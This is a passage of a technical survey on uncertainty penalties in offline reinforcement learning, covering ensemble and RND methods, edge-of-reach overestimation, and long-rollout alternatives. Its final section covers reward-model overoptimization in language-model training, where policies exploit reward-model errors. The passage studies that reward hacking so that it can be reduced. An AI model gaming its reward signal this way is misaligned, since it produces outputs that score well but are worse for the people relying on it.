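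For example, when the data formed a ring in a plane, ordinary RND gave the empty middle scores that overlapped with those on the ring. Distributional RND did not reliably remove the overlap.

Jeong and colleagues replace the random target network with random Fourier features, which are waves of the form

√2 cos(ω·x + b),

with random frequencies ω and offsets b. A bandwidth α controls how quickly the waves vary. The correlation between the target's outputs at two inputs a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2α²). At a distance of 1, this is 0.61 for α = 1 but only 0.0003 for α = 0.25. The designer can thus choose roughly how far from the data an input must be before it counts as new. In toy examples, the new scores separated the data from empty regions more clearly.

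The method also achieved the highest average on the D4RL locomotion datasets among the methods that Jeong and colleagues compared, none of which used an ensemble of value networks:

| Novelty score | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| RND, original runs by Nikulin and colleagues | 85.2 | 76.6 |
| RND, later figures from the same researchers | 82.5 | 61.0 |
| Distributional RND | 85.9 | 76.0 |
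| RND with a Fourier target | 87.8 | 76.6 |

The gain over the original RND runs is 2.6 points on locomotion, and the averages on AntMaze are equal. Jeong and colleagues tuned both the bandwidth and the penalty weight for each dataset. They did not compare the novelty scores with the value errors at the actions their trained policies chose, so fewer blind spots are a plausible but unproven explanation for the gain.

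They also used the score as an exploration bonus. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent kept improving after agents with other bonuses had stopped. It learned earlier on Venture and Freeway and performed about as well as the other RND variants on Frogger. In simulated tasks with the Fetch robot arm, it learned to reach a position fastest and was the only agent to succeed 80 per cent of the time at pushing an object. It also did best at picking up and placing objects, but its final performance at sliding them was similar to the others'. These results show that the score is useful for exploration, which is a less demanding use than as a penalty.

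A faster-varying target is not always better. In the toy examples, a small bandwidth, which makes the target vary faster, made the scores noisy, and this could again leave the policy unable to minimize the penalty. On three datasets of random behaviour, the average return rose from 23.3 to 27.4 as the bandwidth increased from 0.5 to 2.

A small bandwidth can also make sensor noise look like novelty. If ten irrelevant readings in the input each have noise with a standard deviation of half the bandwidth, the target's outputs for two observations of the same situation have an average correlation of only 0.13, so the penalty would be high even in familiar situations. Jeong and colleagues suggest using a larger bandwidth for the irrelevant readings, but this requires knowing which readings are irrelevant.

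## Simulated control: values that stay too high under ensemble penalties

Most experiments with trained policies use ensemble disagreement as the penalty. In a typical experiment, researchers train a policy on a D4RL dataset, predict its return with the learned value networks, and run it in the simulator to measure its real return. They repeat this with several penalty weights. If the prediction stays far above the real return, the penalty has failed to remove the overestimate.

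### What the comparison leaves open

Such a gap isn't enough to establish why the penalty failed, because its weight may have been too small. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, retuned MOPO with an automatic search over the penalty formula, its weight, the number of dynamics models and the length of the simulated rollouts. The standard settings allowed only 1 or 5 for the weight and for the rollout length. On a dataset that mixes mediocre and expert behaviour by a hopping robot, the normalized return rose from 24.9 to 105.8 when the search kept MOPO's own uncertainty formula but chose a weight of 39 and rollouts of 43 steps. The original low return could therefore have been mistaken for evidence that the policy was exploiting errors in the uncertainty estimate.

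Even this result does not prove that the weight was the problem, because longer rollouts also make training rely less on bootstrapped values. Sims and colleagues gave policies the true dynamics and showed that bootstrapping can inflate values by itself. The best weights for the twelve datasets ranged from 0.21 to 39, and finding them required trying policies in the environment itself, as with RND.

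Narrow datasets cause a different problem. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found that ensembles sometimes needed an extra penalty on the policy's actions when the data came only from experts. They suggest that value networks cannot predict a realistic range of values for bad actions if the data contain none. A failure on such a dataset may therefore be due to missing information that no ensemble could supply.

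### When a shared target turns the penalty into a bonus

The main finding of Ghasemipour and colleagues concerns how training uses the disagreement. In many ensemble methods, every value network learns from the same pessimistic target,

r + γ(mean − standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the networks' predictions for the next action. This seems safe because it lowers every target. But lowering the targets can raise the prediction for an action that is not in the data.

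Suppose the recorded actions are 0 and 1, and the networks extrapolate roughly along a straight line. The prediction for action 2 is then twice the target at 1 minus the target at 0. If pessimism lowers the target at 0 by 4 and the target at 1 by 1, the prediction at 2 rises by 2 (−2 + 4). If the networks' disagreement at action 2 is less than 2, the penalized value of that action is higher than it would have been without any pessimism.

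The alternative is to give each network its own target, r + γQᵢ(s′, a′), and subtract the standard deviation only when training the policy. Ghasemipour and colleagues compare the two designs for infinitely wide networks and a fixed policy. Let D be the networks' individual deviations at the policy's next actions before any bootstrapping, and let the matrix C describe how strongly each recorded target affects the predictions there. Repeated backups multiply by B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, and the total penalties are

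independent targets: standard deviation of (B × D)

shared targets: B × (standard deviation of D).

A standard deviation is never negative, so independent targets can only lower the estimate. B can contain negative entries, as in the straight-line example, so shared targets can produce a bonus. Even with independent targets, the estimate can exceed the true value, because they only put it below the ensemble's average, which may be far too high if the networks share an error.

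To check that bonuses are easy to produce, Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated linear value functions with random rewards and random next states. Each dataset had five episodes of five steps, and each state and each action was a vector of 30 numbers. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and discarded the runs in which the values could diverge. Of the remaining runs, 221 had a bonus for at least one of the policy's next actions. That is at least 22 per cent of the remaining runs, but the main text does not give their total, so the exact share is unknown. These bonuses arose without any policy searching for them, and a policy trained on such values would have had a reason to favour the actions that received them.

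Their algorithm with independent targets, MSG, did especially well on AntMaze. The table compares it with two leading methods of the time: conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of actions outside the data, and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids evaluating such actions.

| AntMaze dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
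| Small, diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

These benchmark results are out of date, but the comparison between the two kinds of target is still informative because the programs differed by only two lines. With shared targets, the policies failed completely on AntMaze, whether the ensemble had four networks or 64. On the locomotion tasks, four networks with a shared mean-minus-deviation target did worse than a single network.

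The comparison shows that sharing the target caused the failures, but the failures may not have come from bonuses. When all the entries of B are positive, the shared penalty is at least as large as the independent one, because the deviations add up without cancelling. In a maze where the only reward is at the goal, an accumulated penalty could easily outweigh that reward in the values of distant states. We cannot tell from the returns alone whether excessive caution or optimism caused the failures. MSG also used a CQL-style term that lowers the values of the policy's own actions on every AntMaze dataset except the large maze with "play" data. On that dataset, 64 networks reached 72.6 without the term.

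Later work has adopted the design. For example, *Real-Time Diffusion Policies for Games* (2025) uses independent targets to keep its networks diverse. Separate networks take a lot of computation. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried to reduce it with ensembles whose members share most of their weights, but these were unreliable on AntMaze. Researchers are still looking for a version that needs less computation, for example in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

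### Directions in which the networks agree

An, Moon and colleagues (2021) had earlier obtained good results with a shared target in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*. Their method, SAC-N, trains N value networks towards the reward plus the discounted lowest of their N predictions for the next action, and trains the policy to maximize the lowest prediction. If the predictions are Gaussian, the lowest is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean for two networks, 1.5 for ten and 3.0 for 500. Adding networks therefore also increases the penalty weight, but slowly.

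On 18 locomotion datasets, SAC-N averaged a score of 84.5, compared with 16.2 for the standard algorithm with two networks. But it needed 200 to 500 networks on some hopper datasets. On the "medium-replay" datasets, which contain the varied behaviour of an agent still learning, five or fewer networks were enough.

An and colleagues trace the large numbers to networks whose values change in the same way around a recorded action. Suppose two networks give that action the same value. Both estimates rise by 0.8 for each unit of extra hip torque. For each unit of extra knee torque, the first network's estimate rises by 0.6 and the second's falls by 0.6. The networks therefore disagree more as the knee torque moves away from its recorded value, but changing the hip torque adds no disagreement. The policy can gain 0.8 per unit of extra hip torque under any penalty weight.

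In general, a step of length k in the direction w produces disagreement with a variance of about

k² × wᵀVw,

where V is the covariance matrix of the networks' gradients, the vectors that give each estimate's slope in every action direction. An and colleagues assume gradients of length 1. If the two least similar gradients have a cosine similarity of 1 − ε, they prove that in some direction the variance is at most

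k² × ε(N − 1)/(N × d),

where d is the number of action dimensions. When ε is small, the networks barely disagree along that direction. For nearly parallel gradients of equal length, it also tends to be the direction in which the average value rises fastest, since they differ mostly sideways. Real gradients differ in length as well, which adds some disagreement.

Small ensembles can also leave some action directions without any first-order penalty, because N gradients vary around their mean in at most N − 1 independent directions. With ten networks, this affects at least 15 of the robotic hand's 24 action directions. It cannot explain the hopper, whose actions have only three dimensions, so parallel gradients are a more plausible cause there.

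The remedy, EDAC, adds a training term that reduces how closely the networks' gradients align at recorded actions. It needed fewer than 50 networks on the hopper datasets, and its average score overall was 85.2. On a pen-turning task with only 5,000 recorded human transitions, it scored 52.1, compared with 9.5 for SAC-N.

This is good evidence that gradient diversity makes ensembles more efficient, but weaker evidence that policies had been exploiting the directions in which the networks' gradients align. The gradients may align because the true value rises in that direction. An and colleagues confirmed that the penalty was much larger for random actions than for recorded ones, but random actions seldom follow one particular direction. They also found lower returns where gradients were more alike, but they measured similarity by the least similar pair, whose similarity tends to fall as an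 ensemble grows, so some of this correlation would appear even if alignment did no harm.

EDAC may also work because gradients that point in opposing directions have a smaller average, which makes the average value flatter around recorded actions. The policy then has less to gain by choosing actions outside the data, even if the penalty misses the same errors as before.

### How well penalties track the model's errors

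Lu and colleagues came closer to testing penalties on inputs a policy had chosen. They trained policies in a learned dynamics model without a penalty and selected the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real ones. They then replayed the states and actions from the model in the simulator to get the true next state for each step. For comparison, they tested the same penalties on recordings from other policies. The table shows the rank correlation between each penalty and the model's squared error, where 1 means the two always rise together.

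| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two models | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

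All the penalties were worse at ranking model errors on the inputs that exploiting policies had reached in HalfCheetah, but not in Hopper. These policies were trained without a penalty, so their training rewarded exploiting model errors but did not favour errors with a low penalty. Training a policy against the penalty might weaken the correlation between penalty and error more, so these results probably overestimate how well the penalties would rank errors for such a policy.

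Model errors came in spikes along a rollout rather than growing steadily, so Lu and colleagues also tested whether the penalties could flag the largest errors. The ensemble standard deviation flagged the largest 10 per cent of errors with an AUC of 0.90. It was worse at flagging the 10 per cent of inputs furthest from the dataset, with an AUC of 0.79, which they connect to feature collapse. However, a low penalty far from the data is correct if the model predicts well there. They suggest that such inputs may even explain some of the success of model-based methods, because they give the policy accurate experience beyond the dataset.

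For the largest 1 per cent of errors, the AUC was 0.93 but the average precision was only 0.25, so at a typical threshold, most of the steps the penalty flagged did not have errors that large. A penalty this imprecise lowers the value of many harmless actions, which limits how far a researcher can raise its weight.

### The same score as a limit on change

Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used an uncertainty score to restrict the policy instead of lowering its values. Their method, deep-SPIBB, handles tasks with a fixed list of actions. It estimates the probability β(a|s) that the recorded behaviour chooses each action and then looks for the policy π with the highest value that satisfies

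Σ u(s, a) × |π(a|s) − β(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the actions. Shifting probability from one action to another uses up the limit in proportion to both actions' uncertainty. If u is 0.1 for walking and 0.5 for the leap, and ε is 0.06, the policy can shift at most 10 per cent of its probability from walking to the leap, however high the leap's estimated value is.

With ε = 0, the policy copies the estimated behaviour, whatever errors the uncertainty score contains. A value penalty has no comparable setting. At a weight of zero, the policy favours actions with overestimated values, while at a very large weight, reward has little effect and the policy selects the actions with the lowest uncertainty scores. If a bad action wrongly scores 0.5 and the recorded action scores 1, the policy will select the bad action at a large enough weight, even when its estimated value is low. Increasing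 the weight can therefore make the policy choose an action with an underestimated uncertainty that it would otherwise have avoided.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave deep-SPIBB and the value penalty the same behaviour and uncertainty estimates. They compared the two on ten datasets from two simple tasks, balancing a pole and catching a falling object. Deep-SPIBB beat the value penalty on all ten when they tuned separate limits for training and final use, and on nine with a single limit. The gap was largest on the catching task, where the inputs are images. With 1 per cent of a standard collection of Atari recordings, deep-SPIBB scored two to four times as high as imitation, while the value penalty never matched imitation.

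This pattern fits a policy that exploits a poor uncertainty score, but the comparison has two weaknesses. As written, the update rule subtracts the penalty at the recorded action rather than the next one. Rezaeifar and colleagues had rejected that placement because it has little effect in offline learning. The uncertainty score may also have contributed little to deep-SPIBB's success. On the Atari game Seaquest, a version that derived its uncertainty only from β(a|s) did better than one that scored state-action pairs with an ensemble. Some of the advantage may therefore come from staying close to the recorded behaviour.

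### Newer alternatives to penalizing each action

Even a well-calibrated uncertainty score can give bounds that hold for each action separately but not necessarily for the action that training selects. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their reactor controller. Its bound of three standard deviations would hold with a probability of 99.87 per cent for one action fixed in advance, but that probability is not guaranteed for the best of several hundred actions.

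*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* replaces the penalty with a cautious average. For each state and action, ten dynamics models predict the value of what comes next. The method keeps the five lowest predictions and gives the lower ones more weight. At the default setting, a prediction 1 lower than another gets about 20 times its weight. On HalfCheetah, the predicted return stayed just below the real return throughout training. Across 18 locomotion datasets, the method averaged 91.0, against 88.2 for the best competitor.

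The method's guarantee of a cautious estimate assumes that the true dynamics are almost certainly among the models, so the guarantee would fail if all ten shared an error. More caution did not improve the results. On a HalfCheetah dataset with medium and expert behaviour, the method scored 113.9 when it used all the models in a set of five and 95.5 when it used the lowest four in a set of ten.

Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the value estimate unpenalized and change the action at which training evaluates it. They move the policy's proposed action slightly in the direction that most increases a lower bound on its value. With two value networks and the published setting, the bound is the lower of the two predictions. This adds hardly any computation, but to first order two networks can disagree in only one direction,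 so their disagreement cannot move the action away from errors in other directions.

*Beyond Penalization* (2026) detects unfamiliar actions with a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate data like its training examples, and then regularizes selectively. Whether this detector has fewer blind spots than an ensemble depends on how it scores the actions the policy finds.

### How much of the overestimation comes from blind spots

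The main results of these studies do not compare the penalty with the value error at the finished policy's own actions, so they cannot show that a blind spot caused an overestimate. The linear simulation shows that a penalty can have the wrong sign, but it does not include a policy that seeks out the bonus. Lu and colleagues' correlations show that penalties miss some of the model's errors on exploited inputs, but not how much of the gap in returns these misses explain. Blind spots are a well-supported possible cause of the overestimation, but no experiment here measures how much of it they explain.

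The evidence for bootstrapping is more direct. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) removed the penalty and used uncertainty only to end simulated rollouts, stopping each one when the disagreement among 100 dynamics models exceeded a threshold. When the threshold was the highest disagreement in the dataset, the longer rollouts typically lasted hundreds of steps, and the average return on 12 locomotion datasets was 80.1. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile made rollouts much shorter and reduced the average return to 22.5, with estimated values far above the real returns.

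The stricter threshold kept the policy closer to familiar inputs but made the overestimation worse. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the weight that training gives the value estimate at the end of a rollout. This weight is γ^H after H steps. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.95 after five steps and 0.08 after 256, so in short rollouts nearly all of an error in the final value remains in the target. These runs had no penalty, so the policy could not have been exploiting one.

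Adding a penalty to the long-rollout version did little on average, with a return of 80.4 at a moderate weight and 57.4 at a large one. The effect varied widely between datasets. On recordings of a mediocre hopper, a penalty raised the return from 54.2 to 105.8, while on AntMaze even the smallest weight tested reduced the average from 43.2 to 5.0.

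## Simulated control: overestimation when the model is exact

Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics model with the true dynamics and kept the rest of the training procedure. The policy therefore still trained on rollouts of a few steps, each starting from a recorded state. Values exploded even though the model made no errors, as expected if bootstrapping can inflate values by itself.

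When every penalty for model error is zero, MOPO, MOBILE (the strongest penalized method at the time) and the other methods of this kind become the same unpenalized algorithm, so one set of runs covers them all. If model error were the only danger, removing the penalty would do no harm, because an exact model has no error to penalize.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Any of these methods, exact model |
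|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

The average score fell from 96.7 to 38.5, and five of the nine scores ended below 20. But the score barely fell on two of the three HalfCheetah datasets.

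### How short rollouts create untrained states

MOPO's theorem applies to a policy that runs inside the model indefinitely. In practice, prediction errors accumulate, so most methods stop each rollout after one to five steps and use the value network to estimate the return from later steps. Some states can be reached only on the last step of a rollout, whatever the policy. Sims and colleagues call these "edge-of-reach" states.

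They illustrate the problem with four states, A to D. Rollouts last two steps and start from A or B, the only recorded states. One rollout goes from A to B to C, and another from B to C to D. Training breaks them into single transitions, and each transition updates the value of the state it leaves, using the value of the state it enters. The transition from C to D therefore corrects the value of C. No transition leaves D, because a rollout that reaches D has already used both of its steps. The value of D is used as a target but never gets an update, and more rollouts won't change that.

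As with the robot's leap, maximization then turns arbitrary errors into overestimates. If every action in D is truly worth 10 but the estimates range from 4 to 16, the policy picks the action rated 16, and the error spreads back to the estimates for C, B and A. The policy now favours C because it leads to D, so later rollouts visit D more often, but they still don't try any action there.

Sims and colleagues prove that an error ε at the end of a k-step rollout contributes an error of γ^(k−t)ε at step t. A fixed error therefore shrinks as it spreads back, so this result doesn't explain an explosion. Unlimited growth needs feedback. Ni and colleagues point out that the values of untrained states can drift because they share network weights with trained ones. Suppose that raising the estimate for C by 1 also raises the estimate for D by 1.2. Each round of updates then multiplies the previous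 increase by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and after 300 rounds the increases are about ten billion times as large as at the start.

### Evidence that the untrained states are responsible

The experiment with the exact model shows that short rollouts are enough to cause a collapse. It doesn't establish that they also cause the collapse when the model is learned, where a policy might instead exploit the model's mistakes. Sims and colleagues therefore looked at the rewards that policies collected inside learned models when training without a penalty. Value estimates rose above 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, a constant reward is worth 100 times its size, so the model would have had to hand out rewards of about 10⁸ per step to justify such values. The sampled rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones:

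| Dataset | Reward per step in the model | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

A reward of 3.96 per step gives a value of about 400, so absurd predicted rewards did not cause the collapse, at least on these three datasets. Model error could still have played a role if the model predicted impossible next states and the value network, never trained on such states, overestimated their value. The exact model rules this out, because it cannot produce impossible states and the collapse still happened.

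A toy experiment isolated the cause more directly. The state is a point in a plane, and each action moves it. Rollouts use the exact dynamics, start inside a square and last 10 steps, whereas a full episode lasts 30. Returns improved for the first 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to choose state-action pairs it had never tried, and after about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states. The values then grew without limit, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge regardless of reward.

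Sims and colleagues then repeated the training with one change. Whenever an update used the value of an edge-of-reach state, they supplied the correct value. The values stopped exploding and the policy learned the task, although the correction affected only 0.4 per cent of the states that came up in training. This is strong evidence that a very small set of wrong values caused the whole failure, much like the two blind spots among 10,000 regions. Nobody can apply this remedy to a real problem, since it requires knowing the true values.

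### A correct penalty that gave no protection

With the exact model, MOPO's guarantee holds in full. The model's error is zero everywhere, so a penalty of zero is large enough, and every policy's penalized return equals its real return. The policy with the highest penalized return is therefore the best policy. Training did not find it because training relied on a value network's estimate of the penalized return, and this estimate was wrong at the edge.

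The policies thus moved towards places where the value estimate was badly wrong and the penalty was low, as they would if they were exploiting a faulty uncertainty score. But the score was correct, just as a zero penalty is correct for a leap whose outcome the model predicts perfectly. The score measured uncertainty about the dynamics, and a value estimate can be wrong even when that uncertainty is low.

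A more accurate model can therefore produce a worse policy. On the medium-expert Walker2d data, Sims and colleagues blended the learned model's predictions with the true model's in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the model became more accurate, even though they retuned the penalty weight between 1 and 200.

Dynamics penalties are claimed to work by accident with learned models because edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the data. The dynamics networks also disagree there, so a penalty for model error lowers the values of these states too. Sims and colleagues support this claim with correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among value networks. Even the highest correlation means that one quantity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other, so this overlap is plausibly part of why the penalties work, but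 probably not the whole explanation.

The argument also depends on the benchmark. Sims and colleagues note that dynamics models for these locomotion tasks are very accurate over short rollouts, which leaves little model error to exploit. Both problems could occur together in tasks whose dynamics are harder to learn.

### RAVL: penalizing the value instead of the model

The proposed remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), drops the dynamics penalty and applies EDAC's value ensemble, usually with ten networks, to the simulated rollouts. The networks' predictions tend to differ at edge-of-reach states, so the lowest prediction, which serves as the target, is low there. In the toy environment, the predictions differed much more at these states, and RAVL performed about as well as training with the correct values supplied.

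The ensemble has a different effect here than in EDAC, which trains on recorded data. In EDAC, the networks disagree wherever the policy's action differs from the recorded one, which keeps the policy close to past behaviour. In simulated rollouts, the policy has tried its own actions, so disagreement is high mainly in states from which no rollout has continued. The policy can therefore depart from the recorded behaviour, which may be why RAVL scored 78.7 and 74.9 on two HalfCheetah datasets where EDAC scored 65.9 and 61.3.

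With the exact model, RAVL averaged 96.0 on the nine datasets, compared with 38.5 for the penalized methods, and its lowest score was 76.4. With learned models, it averaged 77.3 on twelve datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 76.0 for EDAC. RAVL has no penalty for model error but nearly matched MOBILE, the best method that has one. This supports the claim that model error was not the main problem on this benchmark.

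RAVL depends more on model quality than this suggests. Sims and colleagues retuned the weight of its diversity term for the exact model, changing it on six of the nine datasets. The penalized methods could not be retuned in the same way because their penalty was zero at any weight, although tuning is unlikely to explain gaps as large as 7 against 101. On tasks with camera images, RAVL kept a dynamics penalty because it improved performance, and averaged 37.6, only slightly above the 35.5 of the method it built on. Like any ensemble, RAVL also misses overestimates that all its networks share.

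### Long rollouts instead of penalties

Ni and colleagues use long rollouts, which limit the damage by giving the last state less weight. They extend the error bound to a rollout of H steps, showing that the error in the first value is at most the discounted sum of the fitting errors at each step plus γ^H times the error at the last state.

Their method, NEUBAY, replaces conservatism with a Bayesian objective. It treats its dynamics models as a sample of possible worlds and trains a policy with memory to do well on average across them. Each rollout uses a single model, so the policy learns to infer from experience which world it is in. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. The dataset covers only one of them, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large uncertainty penalty always plays this familiar machine. The Bayesian agent tries the other briefly and then settles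 on the better of the two, so it gains a lot if the unfamiliar machine is better and loses only a little otherwise.

NEUBAY still uses an uncertainty threshold, but only to end rollouts. The value network then estimates the remaining return as usual, with no penalty for uncertainty. To test how much the threshold matters, Ni and colleagues also trained with fixed-length rollouts. The averages below come from two locomotion datasets, D4RL and the narrower NeoRL.

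| Rollout length | D4RL, 12 datasets | NeoRL, 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 10 steps | 24.8 | 23.2 |
| 256 steps | 70.6 | 62.8 |
| Until the threshold | 80.1 | 64.7 |

Rollout length accounts for most of the gain, and the threshold adds some on D4RL. Short rollouts again caused far fewer problems for HalfCheetah than for the other two robots. This may be because only HalfCheetah's episodes never end early, but neither study tests this.

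An uncertainty score does not need to be as accurate when it is used as a cut-off as when it is used as a penalty. It has to separate severe model errors from ordinary ones, but it need not rank every input correctly. If the score is too low where the model is badly wrong, however, the rollout continues through false predictions. And if the policy quickly reaches a region of high uncertainty, the rollout stops after a few steps, which brings back the problem of short rollouts.

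Long rollouts are possible only if the model stays stable. Ni and colleagues normalized the features inside each dynamics network, which limits how far one prediction can move the state. Without this step, the worst prediction errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests. The method is still somewhat pessimistic because its value targets use the lower of two networks' predictions, a common precaution in ordinary reinforcement learning.

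NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, but only three of these leads were statistically significant. The best conservative methods did better overall, scoring 83.6 on D4RL locomotion and 73.3 on NeoRL. On AntMaze, NEUBAY scored 28.8 against their 64.9. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets with poor behaviour or fairly broad coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per dataset in the real environment. They suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical.

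*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) lengthens rollouts without using an uncertainty score. Its model predicts the result of a whole sequence of actions at once, so a rollout of 100 steps in chunks of ten needs ten predictions instead of 100, which limits the build-up of model errors. To keep the policy near the data, the method trains a network to imitate the recorded behaviour, draws several candidate action sequences from it and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The policy has no penalty to exploit and searches only a handful of plausible candidates, but the value network can still overrate one of them.

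*MAC-v2* (Park and Levine, 2026) shows that the approach also works from camera images, with rollouts of more than 100 steps. On 25 simulated manipulation tasks, its method succeeded 68 per cent of the time on average, compared with 36 per cent for the best alternative. Two older methods that combine five-step rollouts with uncertainty penalties succeeded 1 per cent of the time. The methods differ in many other ways, so rollout length cannot explain the whole difference. On two control tasks from another benchmark, one of the older methods did better, scoring 44 against 31.

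## Language models: outputs that every reward model overrates

Best-of-N sampling from a language model avoids the bootstrapping that inflated values in simulated control. If it selects bad responses, the cause must be the reward models, the penalty or its weight. Researchers can also read the selected responses and see what the reward models overrated.

### How disagreement lowers a score

A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one. It gives each response a score r, and the Bradley–Terry model turns a difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

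P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88 per cent.

An ensemble of reward models gives each response several scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine them: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose five reward models score response A 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0, and all five score response B 3. B gets 3 under every rule. A gets a mean of 4, a minimum of 0 and, with λ = 0.5, a penalized mean of 2, so A wins under the mean and B wins under the two more cautious rules.

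These rules need scores on a common scale, which ordinary training doesn't provide. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt doesn't change any Bradley–Terry probability. One model might score two answers 3 and 1 while another scores them −7 and −9. Both models rate the first answer two points higher, yet the variance between their scores is large, and the minimum for both answers comes from the second model. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero, so both models would give roughly 1 and −1.

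### A gold model in place of people

Overoptimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising during optimization while true quality falls. Detecting it with human judges would take many judgements, so researchers often use a synthetic setup from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large "gold" reward model labels the training pairs for smaller reward models. Researchers then optimize against the smaller models and treat the gold model's score as the true quality.

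Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and reward models with between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The five members of each ensemble had the same pretraining and data, and differed only in the starting weights of their final layer and the order of the training examples. In one version of the experiment, the researchers flipped 25 per cent of the labels because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

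The best-of-N experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With clean labels, none of the three rules led to overoptimization, and they improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent over a single reward model. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75 per cent, and only the mean led to overoptimization; the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent when training the language model itself. With PPO, then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, both cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest without visibly reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a KL weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

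Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during training with noisy labels. The ensemble's variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only by about 20 per cent with a variance penalty. The gold score was also higher with the penalty. Together, these results are good evidence that the policy was exploiting errors of individual reward models and that the penalty prevented it. Low disagreement alone would not rule out exploitation, because a policy can exploit an error that all the reward models share without raising their disagreement.

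Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, gave a reason for using an uncertainty penalty as well as a KL penalty. For a sampled response y, the usual KL term subtracts β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the reward, where π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model. Suppose a bad response has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the policy and 1 in 500 under the starting model. The logarithm is −0.69, so the response earns a small bonus instead of a penalty. If the reward model also overrates the response, neither the reward nor the KL term discourages it.

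Zhai and colleagues therefore subtracted the ensemble's standard deviation as well. To save memory, they built the ensemble from small trainable additions to one frozen model, and they added a training term to make these additions differ. They tested the method on summarization, with preferences from a gold model, and on dialogue, with human preferences. They reported that the penalty largely removed overoptimization. For dialogue, however, the gold model was trained partly on the same collection of human preferences as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors.

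### Human preferences and shared habits

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on a larger scale. At each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds. They fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that are faithful to the article. They trained the reward models for the first two tasks on human preferences, and those for news summaries on labels for whether one text follows from another.

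On held-out data, the 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time in both preference tasks. Training a summarizer against one model made the rankings of all the models less similar, especially across pretraining runs. Disagreement between models is therefore informative, but ensembles are usually built from a single pretrained model, which loses much of that information.

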